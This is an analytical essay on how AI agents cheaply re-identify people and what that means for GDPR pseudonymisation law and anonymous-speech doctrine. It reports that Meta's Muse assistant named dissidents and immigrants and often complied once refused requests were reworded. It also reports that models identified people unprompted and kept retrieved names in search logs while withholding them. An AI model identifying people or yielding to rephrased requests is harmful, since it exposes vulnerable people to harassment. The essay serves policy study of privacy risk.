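An agent that searches the open web gives a single result for precision and recall, and nobody can tell how much of that result depends on the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that matches people between two fixed sets of profiles, using the same four stages of extraction, search, reasoning and calibration. An attacker can set a threshold at the calibration stage to choose how many mistakes to tolerate.

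In one test, researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. An employer who has a CV and wants to find its owner's forum account faces the same kind of problem. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of the matches would be right, a version of the Netflix algorithm found 0.1 per cent of the people. Searching for similar profiles found 4.4 per cent, and letting a language model reason over the 100 closest candidates raised that to 45.1 per cent.

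A harder test used only opinions about films. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the main film forum and in a smaller one, and tried to match the two halves of each person's activity. At 99 per cent precision, the full system found 2.8 per cent of them and the Netflix algorithm found none. Users who had mentioned more films were much easier to match. At 90 per cent precision, the system found 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A third test compared users' general Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap, and the system matched about a third of the users at 99 per cent precision.

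These results suggest that the cost of identifying someone now depends less on the searcher's skill than on how much the target has written. It is still expensive to identify a person who has posted twice under a handle, but finding someone who has posted for ten years may cost a few dollars.

A larger candidate pool protects people only modestly. On the LinkedIn task, recall at 90 per cent precision was 68.3 per cent among 1,000 accounts and 55.2 per cent among 89,000. Extrapolating the trend gives about 45 per cent among a million accounts, but that pool is far larger than any the researchers tested.

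All these tests guaranteed that the right person was in the pool. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens otherwise:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who are in the pool. TPR is recall, FMR is the share of targets in the pool for whom the system gives a wrong name, and FPIR is the share of targets not in the pool for whom it gives any name. The invented example in the opening section, where precision fell from 91 to 9 per cent, used a TPR of 0.5 and an FMR and FPIR of 0.05 each.

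The researchers report that their system could still find about 9 per cent of the findable people at 90 per cent precision when only one target in 10,000 was in the pool. That claim is weaker than it looks because they estimated the FPIR, the rate at which the system names someone when the target is absent, from only 5,000 absent targets. If the system had named someone for just one of them, the estimated precision would have been about 4 per cent, so the reported result requires that it named no one for any of them. But an error rate too low to show up in 5,000 trials could still be several in 10,000, and then nearly all the names would be wrong. The evidence is much better for searches within a group known to include the target than for searches of a whole population.

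### What the model already knows

A language model may recognise someone without searching because its training data included pages about that person. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training collections include Reddit and Hacker News but not LinkedIn. They point out that memory alone would not explain why results improved when the models reasoned for longer.

Wen and Li measured the effect of memory directly. They needed interviews whose subjects' identities they already knew, so they started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users take questions from the public. They had a model use the web pages those people had linked to write realistic interviews about using AI at work, then removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these from real interviews. The five best of fifteen model set-ups each named between 47.0 and 48.3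 per cent of the subjects.

With web search switched off, three models whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, named between 15 and 28 per cent of the people. In about half of their successes with search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash had guessed the name before reading any results and used the web to confirm it. They still got about 80 per cent of those cases right without search.

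This limits what lawmakers can achieve by closing sources. Sealing a file or restricting bulk access to a platform makes a search harder, but it does not remove anything from a model that someone has already downloaded. The effect is probably smaller for private people than for Wen and Li's subjects, who had all put their names and work online. The experimenters blocked results from the Reddit forum during searches but could not remove the forum's content from what the models had learned.

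For everyone else, identification depends on whether a search finds a page that names them. When the results included such a page, the models identified the person 91 per cent of the time, but even the best model retrieved one for only 53 per cent of the subjects. Because finding the page is now the hard part, people who appear on few public pages still have some protection.

The models' confidence ratings were also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. Across six set-ups, between 18 and 45 per cent of all the names they offered were correct, compared with between 89 and 97 per cent of those they marked as high confidence. An attacker can therefore discard most of the errors at no extra cost by keeping only the high-confidence names. The remaining errors point to real people. When the right name was in the search results and the model did not choose it, the model named some other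 specific person 82 per cent of the time.

In 2023 Nyffenegger and colleagues tested whether language models could identify people in anonymised Swiss judgments. As Lermen and colleagues summarise it, the models did well at identifying people from Wikipedia text, which is the kind of text they remember, but even the best struggled with the redacted judgments. Wen and Li provide indirect evidence of how fast this has changed. They compared newer models on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 42 per cent of the subjects with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95 per cent. The older model was also a small one, so progress over time does not explain the whole gap, and a judgment contains less autobiography than an interview. Still, a court reassured by the 2023 result would be relying on tests of models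 that are now several generations old.

### Starting from a name

Paleka and colleagues published the most recent study on 1 December 2026. Like the reporters who wanted Charles Medico's rap sheet, their agent starts with a person's name and enough detail to tell that person from others who share it, then looks for whatever else it can find. The paper therefore measures the cost of investigating a known person rather than unmasking an anonymous one. It opens with a claim close to Surden's argument, that online "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation".

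The researchers compared the agent with three professional investigators on 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers, covering family, relationships and where they lived. According to Antipov, the investigators could use their usual databases and AI tools. They spent about four hours on each volunteer and answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent matched that score for $16 and reached 78 per cent at an average cost of $70. It also correctly answered 15 questions that none of the investigators got right.

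Each correct answer cost about $41 for the investigators and about $2.30 for the agent at the same score. The agent's further answers cost roughly $19 each, so the price rises once a cheap search has found the easy facts. The sample was only seven people, and the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit addresses as they normally might.

The team then gave the agent a larger budget and had it write dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, puts the average dossier at 12,800 words and about $100. Volunteers rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce the same dossier, or about $2,200 at the investigators' rate. The measured comparison of $284 with $16 is more reliable, because the volunteers were guessing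 and most had presumably never commissioned an investigation.

The opening section used invented figures of $2,000 for an investigator and $5 for software. The investigator figure was about right for a thorough investigation, but a thorough investigation by software costs about $100.

About 80 per cent of the volunteers saw at least one fact they had thought extremely hard to find. One learned that the dates of two relationships in his dossier revealed an affair. Another saw a home address that he believed was nowhere online, which the agent had inferred from a family email address. 爱范儿 reports that the agent also found an anonymous social media account that one volunteer had used for years.

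That last finding matters for anonymous speech. An employer who wants to know which of 50 employees runs an account could investigate all 50 by name instead of starting from the account. This would cost about $800 at the agent's cheaper setting and $14,200 at the investigators' price. It is less certain that the agent would find the account, because answering questions about someone's family is a different task from finding a profile that the person has deliberately kept separate.

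The dossiers also contained mistakes, and about 97 per cent of the volunteers found at least one. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3 per cent of the statements were classed as false and another 2 per cent as uncertain. One dossier identified a family cat's Facebook account as the volunteer's sister. Another wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating his achievements, an accusation he thought could end a career. A reader who doesn't know the subject has little chance of spotting one false statement in thirty when the rest are accurate.

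### Assistants that anyone can use

Research teams build their own agents and usually withhold the details, but consumer products show what a person with no training can do. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in September 2026, and journalists spent two days testing whether it would find people. *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the journalists asked for members of groups that included Iranian dissidents, undocumented immigrants and women who had posted about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Each request returned between 10 and 100 accounts, in some cases with full names and employers.

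Muse also linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner and named a person whom news reports had left anonymous for fear of persecution. It sometimes refused, citing the risk of harassment, but often complied when the request was repeated or slightly reworded. Meta's terms forbid using its AI services to invade people's privacy. Two days of spot checks are not enough to estimate an error rate, and Muse may have linked some of the accounts to the wrong people.

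Muse has an advantage over other assistants because it can search Facebook and Instagram posts, which Meta does not open to general searching by outsiders. The limits on bulk access that Lermen and colleagues recommended would raise the cost for an outside attacker, but would not restrict an assistant that the platform supplies to the public.

A model may also identify someone without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave models two ten-row tables, one of them anonymised, that had exactly one person in common, and asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. While answering, Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 77 per cent of cases on average, OpenAI's o4-mini in 40 per cent and GPT-5 in 13 per cent. The matching was easy because the tables were so small, so these figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in real offices.

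Laws that punish deliberate re-identification are hard to apply to accidental matches. The analyst in these tests never asked who anyone was, and a company that had promised to keep the tables separate could join them unintentionally.

### Recognising someone by how they write

People who leave out every biographical detail still have habits of phrasing and subject. Scholars have long attributed texts to authors by counting common words and sentence patterns, usually in long documents. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested much shorter texts, the messages people type to chatbots.

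Some companies now relay such messages to AI providers without the sender's account or internet address. The provider still sees the text and may hold years of earlier conversations under customers' names. Pham and colleagues simulated this situation with two collections of real conversations. They treated the oldest three quarters of each collection as the provider's named history and tried to match the newest quarter to it. Their method converted each conversation into a list of numbers that captures its content and wording, then looked for the most similar list in the history. The median conversation contained about 50 words from the user.

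The method correctly identified between 50 and 75 per cent of roughly 30 software developers in at least one conversation, and up to 10 per cent of 500 to 1,500 general users. The smaller pool is part of the reason for the difference. Developers probably also return to the same projects, which makes them easier to recognise.

Both results have a false acceptance rate of 10 per cent, which means the method wrongly matched one in ten users who had no named history. If a relay service had equal numbers of users with and without a named history, a 10 per cent success rate would produce at least one wrong identification for every correct one. The method therefore gives an investigator only a lead on general users, but it is already a serious threat to developers.

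Agents identify people from their wording as well as from facts about them. In one of the interviews Ko and colleagues studied, the agent matched a scientist's description of a research philosophy to a nearly identical sentence on a public profile, and used the scientist's role in the project to confirm the identification.

### Attempts to raise the cost again

If editing a text could make identification expensive again, a statute that relies on removing identifiers might need only a better list of what to remove. Wen and Li tested several kinds of editing on their 143 interviews, using twelve model set-ups. Before any editing, the set-ups identified 75.1 per cent of the subjects on average. This figure is high because the researchers chose interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified.

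| Treatment | Characters changed | Average share still named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and organisations | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask them, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Cut passages that earlier attacks had used | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace personal details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking is the defense closest to what a frozen list of identifiers requires, and it protected people the least. After masking, at least one model could still name the subject in 85 per cent of the interviews. As in the hospital notes that Jiang and colleagues studied, the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a job mentioned with a project and a span of years. People who rely on text-cleaning tools before they send a complaint or a leak have the same problem.

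False details worked better, but they make a record useless for many purposes. A hospital cannot give a patient in a research file a different illness, and a court cannot publish invented facts. Several models also detected that the false details contradicted the rest of an interview, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

Cutting the passages that attackers had used is more promising. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to find such passages, so the editing can be updated as attackers improve. The method still left more than a third of the subjects exposed, and the researchers have not yet tested it on other kinds of text. Pham and colleagues found that the rewriting tools they tested made almost no difference on chatbot messages.

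Developers can also tell a model not to identify people. In Wen and Li's test, such an instruction cut the average to 21.6 per cent, a bigger drop than with any of the editing methods. But in 37 per cent of the cases where the model withheld a name, it had already retrieved that name during its search, and whoever runs the system could read it in the search record. In more than half of the cases where it withheld a name, the model still described the subject in detail.

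Such instructions can get in the way of legitimate work. Ko and colleagues tried a similar one on their paired tables. When the user had named a target, matches by Claude 4.5 fell from 98 to 3 per cent, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 99 to 45 per cent. GPT-5 lost only about five points of usefulness. Developers also cannot enforce an instruction on a model that someone else has downloaded, and two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's main test used downloadable models.

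One of Paleka and colleagues' volunteers planted false information online to mislead searchers, including a fictional girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements and a wrong birth year on a social media profile. 爱范儿 reports that the agent checked these against other sources and wrote in the dossier that the subject appeared to be deliberately obscuring his details. Only the fictional girlfriend had any effect, raising the cost of the search by about 5 per cent.

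## Court rulings and guidance on pseudonymised data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the clearest example of a law that takes into account the cost of identifying people. Its duties apply only to information about an "identified or identifiable" person, so they don't cover anonymous data. A company needs no legal basis to use anonymous data, does not have to tell anyone about it, and may sell it.

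Recital 26, in the regulation's preamble, explains how to decide whether someone is identifiable. The test covers all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, either by the controller (the organisation that decides how and why to use the data) or by someone else. What is reasonably likely depends on objective factors such as the cost and time required, given available technology and technological developments. The drafters therefore expected the cost to change and allowed the law's application to change with it.

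The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first worked through the test in *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites that kept visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that devices use to connect to the internet. The government could not tell from an address who the visitor was, but the visitor's internet provider could. The CJEU held that the addresses were personal data for the government if it had a legal way to get the provider's information. A means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. In the inequality given earlier, the disproportionate effort is C and the legal prohibition is S.

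*OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release in which the EU's anti-fraud office described a researcher without naming her. The CJEU asked whether readers could reasonably identify her by combining the description with information online. Because press releases are written for journalists, those readers included investigative journalists, who are better at research than most people. An ordinary reader with an AI agent can now do some of the same research, so officials have to leave more out of such descriptions.

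### The comments sent to Deloitte

The CJEU explained the test most fully in its judgment of 4 September 2025 in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In 2017 it arranged the transfer of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to Banco Santander, and many shareholders and creditors lost their investments. The accounting firm Deloitte then assessed for the SRB whether those investors would have done better in an ordinary insolvency, and the SRB invited them to comment before it decided on compensation.

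People registered with proof of identity and later answered seven questions on an online form. Software gave every comment a random 33-digit code, and the SRB staff who read the comments could not see who had written them. The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people, most of them duplicates. In June 2019 it put the 1,104 comments about Deloitte's valuation on a secure server, where a limited number of Deloitte staff could read them. Only the SRB could connect a code to a name.

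Five complaints followed because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to tell people who would receive their data. The SRB argued that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands. In 2023, the EU's General Court annulled the Supervisor's decision.

The CJEU set that judgment aside but accepted a large part of the SRB's argument. It held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so the comments were information about their authors. They remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte could not undo the coding while it controlled the comments, and that the coding prevented it in practice from identifying the authors by any other means, including "cross-checking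 with other factors".

The CJEU did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions because it did not need to. When an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them about likely recipients, and only its own ability to identify those people matters at that point. The SRB should therefore have mentioned Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could later identify anyone.

The CJEU sent the one remaining argument, about whether the Supervisor had respected the SRB's right to good administration, back to the General Court. LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* that the parties then dropped the case, and the General Court accepted the withdrawal on 19 December 2025. An official in the Supervisor's office told LaCasse that the CJEU's judgment was still "fully valid and binding". The General Court never returned to the facts, so the leading European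 case on pseudonymised data contains no finding about whether the recipient could have identified anyone.

### For and against a relative test

Lawyers call this approach relative, because the same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. The CJEU gave two main reasons for it. First, if coded data were always personal for everyone, the recital's instructions about cost and time would have no practical effect. Second, the law imposes duties, such as informing the person concerned, that an organisation cannot perform if it cannot find out who that person is. A practical argument for the approach is that it gives a hospital a reason to code its records well, since it can then send them to an independent research institute with fewer legal burdens.

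The Supervisor argued that data is personal as long as somebody holds the key. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, supported the Supervisor in court. The EDPB warned that otherwise a controller could avoid the law by sending data to an outsider without the key, who could then share, publish or export it freely.

In reply, the CJEU relied on its earlier case law about passing data on. If it "cannot be ruled out" that the next recipient could identify the people concerned, the data is personal for that transfer and for whatever the next recipient does with it. This is stricter than the main test, under which a holder may ignore an insignificant risk of identification.

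EDRi's *When data relate to us*, a commentary from a European network of digital rights groups, warns against reading too much into the outcome because the SRB's dataset was unusual. The SRB had merged duplicate comments and grouped them by theme, so Deloitte could not tell whether one person or several had made a point. Few companies prepare a customer file this carefully before they share it.

### A recipient with an agent

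In 2019 it was easy to believe that Deloitte could not identify the people who wrote the comments, because someone would have had to take each comment and look for a shareholder who had said the same thing elsewhere. At the $72 an hour that Paleka and colleagues' investigators charged, spending one hour on each of the 1,104 comments would have cost about $79,000. An AI agent at $1 to $4 a profile could try them all for about $1,100 to $4,400, which is hard to call a disproportionate effort for a large accounting firm.

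Most attempts to identify the people who commented would probably fail. Agents do badly on short texts with few personal clues, and the form allowed only short answers about a bank valuation. Even if an agent matched 3.4 per cent of the comments to a person, the share Wen and Li achieved with Anthropic's much longer interviews, that would be only about 38 comments. An agent would be most likely to identify a shareholder who had made the same unusual criticism in a blog post or a newspaper interview.

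However, a few successes might be enough. In draft guidance published in July 2026, the EDPB treats a technique as successful even if it identifies just one person in a large dataset. If the holder does not separate the identifiable records from the rest, the whole dataset counts as personal data. Identification also requires that the holder can tell which results to trust. In the EDPB's example, an organisation infers one employee's salary correctly but cannot tell whose salary it got right, so it has not identified anyone. Agents do much better, because the names they mark as high confidence are usually right.

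The CJEU's reasoning would still apply to a recipient with an AI agent, but it would probably lead to a different answer for free text. Deloitte still could not work out a name from a random 33-digit code, because only the SRB's database connects the two. But an agent might identify a comment's author by finding something similar they had written under their own name. Security measures can reduce this risk. If staff could read the comments only on a server that blocked copying and had no web access, they could not easily give the text to an agent, however cheap agents became.

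### The EDPB's draft guidelines

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July for public consultation, would replace the opinion that European regulators have followed since 2014. The guidelines' three criteria for anonymous data update those in that opinion.

A dataset meets the first criterion, No Record Isolation, if it contains no unique combination of details that relates to a single person. Longer records are more likely to be unique, so almost any dataset containing a long comment or medical history fails.

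No Linkage concerns matches with other data about the same person. The EDPB thinks answers to an opinion survey may pass if they include no demographic details. That is plausible for answers on a scale from one to five, but less so for free-text answers.

The No Inference criterion concerns what someone could deduce from the data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that it has six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. An inference breaks the criterion only if it concerns a particular identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the data itself instead of general knowledge.

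Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the holder has to check whether anyone could use that failure to identify a person. The holder can do this separately for each organisation that might get the data, as in the SRB case, or take the simpler and more cautious approach of ignoring the differences between them.

A holder that wants to call its data anonymous usually has to explain why nobody will identify the people in it. The table shows how the EDPB would treat the common explanations.

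| Explanation | Weight in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| It would cost too much | Counts if the effort is disproportionate, but seldom true of known techniques |
| The recipient lacks the skill | Fails if the recipient could easily hire someone |
| The recipient has no reason to | The EDPB advises against relying on it |
| The law forbids it | Usually counts, unless evidence shows that the ban does not work |
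| The contract forbids it | Does not count as a legal ban, and can only support technical measures |

The EDPB distrusts motive because it is hard to prove and may change. People also identify others by accident, or because someone forces them to. For example, the models that Ko and colleagues tested accidentally matched people while answering ordinary questions. The value of the information still matters to the extent that it would offset the cost of getting it, so a regulator may consider V, the value of a correct match in the inequality, but should not rely on an organisation's statement that it is not interested.

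The EDPB starts by assuming that people obey legal bans. Evidence can rebut this assumption, for instance if nobody enforces the ban, if the likely gain exceeds the risk, if the data is poorly protected, or if others have broken the ban in similar situations. These factors are close to those that make up S, the expected penalty. In the EDPB's example, a media company wants to share data with a local authority and keeps the information that would reveal the names on its own ageing servers. The data is anonymous for the authority, because the authority will obey the law against hacking. But criminals abroad might intercept the data and break into the servers, so the company decides to improve its security before sharing the data.

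Contracts get less weight because the parties can change or ignore them. The EDPB wants any contractual promise to be reliable, verifiable and enforceable, and even then treats it only as an addition to technical protection. A promise not to identify anyone is a standard clause in data-sharing agreements, but it is easy to sign, and the people in the data will rarely learn if someone breaks it.

Cost has become the weakest of these explanations. The EDPB says that most known techniques run on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, and that time and cost would not generally be prohibitive. They may still matter where the extra information is scattered or hard to find, but the EDPB expects AI agents to make finding it easier, at least in public sources. If the EDPB is right, cost, the first factor Recital 26 mentions, will seldom decide a case, and the outcome will depend mostly on who can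 get the extra information.

### When anonymous data becomes personal again

According to paragraph 35 of the draft, the likelihood of identifying people from released data typically rises over time, as techniques improve and more information becomes available. Once that likelihood is no longer insignificant, the data is personal again, and the controller is accountable for how it uses the data. The EDPB therefore recommends checking the likelihood from time to time.

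Under paragraph 35, a file that a hospital published as anonymous in 2018 could become personal data in 2026 even if nobody had changed it. Every university that still had a copy would then be storing health data, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, and would need a legal basis for doing so. Under HHS's guidance on American health data, by contrast, the expiry of an expert's certificate does not by itself change the status of copies already released.

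A footnote near the start of the draft softens this. The EDPB does not expect a new assessment from a controller that judged its data anonymous under the 2014 opinion before the new guidelines came out, although it calls periodic checks good practice. The footnote is most naturally read as excusing these controllers from redoing the assessment, but not from the consequences if the data has become identifiable. Even so, it relaxes the expectation for the wrong group, because assessments from 2015 or 2020 are the most likely to be out of date. They took no account of agents that search the web for a few dollars. A controller that relies on the footnote may learn that paragraph 35 applies to it only when someone complains.

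### The IQVIA decisions

Two national regulators have already faced the argument that the SRB judgment puts a database outside data protection law. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, describes in *Health data* (2026) the €5 million fine it imposed on IQVIA Operations France on 26 May 2026. The company, part of an international health-data group, sells studies to drug makers. It ran two databases that the CNIL had authorised, one with data from about 14,000 pharmacies and the other with data from several thousand doctors, together covering tens of millions of people.

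IQVIA argued that, after the SRB judgment, its data was anonymous and the GDPR did not apply. The CNIL's sanctions committee concluded that the data was only pseudonymous. Each patient had a unique identifier that allowed IQVIA to follow their care over time. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Anonymisation through the eyes of the French data protection authority* (2026), the identifier in the pharmacy database was the same at every pharmacy. The records also included year of birth, sex, family doctor and prescriptions, and, in the doctors' database, marital status, number of children, diagnoses and sick leave. The committee found that combining the records with public information could identify people. It added that, before the SRB judgment, IQVIA had never disputed that the data was personal, and that the company had itself applied for the authorisations.

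IQVIA was fined for how it handled data that the committee held to be personal. For example, none of the four pharmacies that inspectors checked had told customers about the transfer, and some pharmacy software sent IQVIA the data of people who had refused.

Italy's regulator reached the same conclusion on 23 September 2026 and fined IQVIA's Italian company €7 million. The EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) says IQVIA's database covered about a million patients of 800 family doctors. IQVIA claimed it was anonymous, but again each patient had a persistent identifier attached to a detailed history. The database also contained directly identifying information on about 3,370 patients. IQVIA can avoid the GDPR's duties in future only if the doctors anonymise the data before sending it.

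These decisions are good evidence that, after the SRB judgment, regulators will not accept a holder's unsupported claim that it cannot identify people. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a persistent identifier and a long medical history would have made patients identifiable ten years ago to an investigator willing to spend the time, and neither regulator's published account bases its conclusion on searches having become easier. The harder case will be a dataset that was difficult to exploit when its holder cleared it but has since become easy to exploit.

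The French case was also slow. The CNIL began investigating after a television report prompted complaints. PPC Land's *CNIL fines IQVIA EUR5m for health data warehouse breaches* (2026) dates the inspections to July and autumn 2021, nearly five years before the fine. General-purpose agents that search the web did not exist at the time of the inspections.

### The proposal to change the definition

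In November 2025 the European Commission, which had supported the SRB in court, proposed writing the relative test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2026) describes the new definition as an attempt to codify the CJEU's recent case law.

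The CJEU had held that giving data to a person with the means to identify someone makes the data personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the sender. The Commission's proposal departed from the judgment on this point: information would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone from it. Companies would have had less reason to ask what customers could do with a file before selling it, while customers were becoming better able to identify people.

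The member states rejected the change. Meeting as the Council of the EU, they agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition and added an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. The Council did adopt the Commission's idea of letting developers use personal data to build and run AI systems on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Developers would then have less need to claim that their training data is anonymous. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("more AI training, less data protection"), criticises the Council's position for weakening privacy.

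None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Parliament, the Council and the Commission must then negotiate a common text, and any line could still change. Until they agree, Recital 26 and the CJEU's reading of it continue to apply.

### Two ways the regime could fail

Recipients of pseudonymised data may claim they cannot identify anyone when they now can. Under the relative test, an organisation usually assesses its own capacity first. If it concludes that it cannot identify anyone, it has no GDPR duties towards the people in the file, who will not hear from it and cannot ask it to delete anything. Before AI agents, such a claim was often true, and an outsider could roughly check it by asking whether the organisation employed specialists or held matching data. Now anyone with a subscription to an AI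 service can attempt a match, so an organisation may be able to identify people even if none of its staff know how.

Existing law limits this danger. The original controller still has the key and remains fully responsible, and after the SRB judgment it must name its recipients from the start. The EDPB also says that data that is personal for a controller is personal for a contractor working on its instructions, so a retailer cannot make its customer records anonymous by sending them to an outside analyst. But an independent recipient can still go unnoticed by regulators. The CNIL inspected IQVIA, a large company that had applied to it for permission, only after a television report led people to complain that patients were not being told about the use of their data. A small data buyer that never contacts a regulator is much less likely to be inspected.

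The opposite danger is that too much data counts as personal for anyone to apply the law as intended. If an agent can connect even a few anonymous comments to their authors, visitors' books, product reviews, staff surveys and old research interviews may all contain personal data. A museum that keeps such comments would need a legal basis for storing them and would have to consider whether to inform people whose names it does not know.

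Two GDPR provisions make this less absurd than it sounds. Article 11 says that a controller need not collect extra information to identify someone just to comply with the regulation. Without it, the law would push organisations to identify people in order to tell them about their privacy. Article 14 excuses a controller that got the data from someone else from informing people where this would take disproportionate effort. This second exemption also depends on identification being expensive, so cheap identification weakens it in the same way. A museum with an AI agent could find some of the authors for a few dollars each, so it could no longer say that contacting them was too much trouble.

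The relative test was meant to limit the law's reach by exempting organisations that cannot identify anyone. It works only while organisations differ in what they can find out. When the information needed to identify people is public, AI agents shrink those differences, so a file that is personal data for one holder will usually be personal data for the others. The differences remain when that information is a private key or an unpublished list, and the test still distinguishes the SRB from Deloitte. Regulators could keep the law workable by concentrating on free text and long personal histories, and by accepting that properly coded tables without such detail are anonymous for most recipients.

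Of the two failures, unfounded claims by recipients that they cannot identify people will probably come first, because a recipient only has to keep quiet. The law would become unmanageable only if regulators enforced its full reach, and a case that takes nearly five years suggests that they could do this for only a small part of the data. Organisations that quietly identify people would then run little risk, while cautious ones, such as hospitals and universities, would stop sharing data they could once have lawfully released.

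## Court rulings on anonymous speech

Under European data law, an organisation's duties depend on what it could find out about the people in a file. American courts instead protect anonymous speakers by limiting when anyone can force a third party to name them.

The line of cases began with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama had tried to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a judge ordered the group to name its members in the state. It refused, and the judge fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court sided unanimously with the group, which had shown that members whose names became known had lost jobs and received threats. Alabama argued that private citizens had done this, not the state. The Court answered that private reprisals took hold "only after the initial exertion of state power", meaning the order to name the members.

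In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that banned handbills unless they carried the names and addresses of the people responsible. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it overturned a $100 fine on Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Ohio said it needed its ban on anonymous campaign literature to prevent fraud and libel, but it already had laws against false statements in elections.

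The Court returned to compelled disclosure on 29 April 2026, after New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed donor information from First Choice, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres. The justices held unanimously that the subpoena injured the group as soon as the state issued it, before any court had enforced it (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). Justice Gorsuch wrote that such demands deter supporters even if only officials will see the names (Mother Jones, *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers*, 2026). The ruling lets First Choice challenge the subpoena in federal court but did not settle whether New Jersey may have the names.

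### What a plaintiff has to show

Dendrite International, a New Jersey company, sued several anonymous users of a Yahoo message board in May 2000. One of them, John Doe No. 3, had posted that Dendrite was changing its accounting to boost its earnings and that its president was trying and failing to sell the company. Yahoo required users to register with their real names, so Dendrite asked a judge for permission to get John Doe No. 3's from Yahoo. The judge refused. The New Jersey Superior Court (2001) upheld his decision in *Dendrite v. Doe* and set out steps for other judges to follow.

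The plaintiff must first try to tell the user about the request, including by posting a message on the same board, and the judge must give the user a reasonable time to oppose it.

The plaintiff must then set out the exact statements it objects to.

The third requirement is a prima facie case, which means enough evidence on every element of the claim to succeed if nobody contradicts it. Dendrite's complaint would have passed the lenient test that courts normally apply at the start of a lawsuit. But the company had to show that the posts had harmed it, and a vice-president said only that they "may" make hiring harder. Dendrite also blamed the posts for falls in its share price, but the price rose more often than it fell on the days after a post.

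If the plaintiff passes the earlier steps, the judge weighs the user's right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the plaintiff's need for the name. Dendrite's request failed at the third step, but the same trial judge let Dendrite seek the names of two other users.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a Delaware town councilman sued over insulting posts signed "Proud Citizen". Delaware's Supreme Court kept the notice requirement and said plaintiffs must present enough evidence to justify a trial. It dropped the final weighing, reasoning that the evidence test "is itself the balance" (quoted in The IT Law Wiki). Plaintiffs did not have to prove what the speaker knew or intended, which is very hard to do before they know who the speaker is.

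The *Cahill* test is simpler and more predictable. *Dendrite*'s balancing step lets a judge protect a speaker who would be attacked or fired if identified, even when the claim against them is plausible. The Maryland Court of Appeals kept that step in *Independent Newspapers, Inc. v. Brodie*.

### The unstated premise

These tests protect a speaker's name only as long as the plaintiff needs a court order to learn it. The Dendrite judges drew on a 1999 federal ruling, *Columbia Insurance Co. v. Seescandy.com*, which described injured people pursuing a wrongdoer from one internet provider to the next with "little or no hope" of learning who it was. A plaintiff at the time had a few posts, a handle and no practical way to connect them to a person, so a court could protect the name by controlling access to the provider's records.

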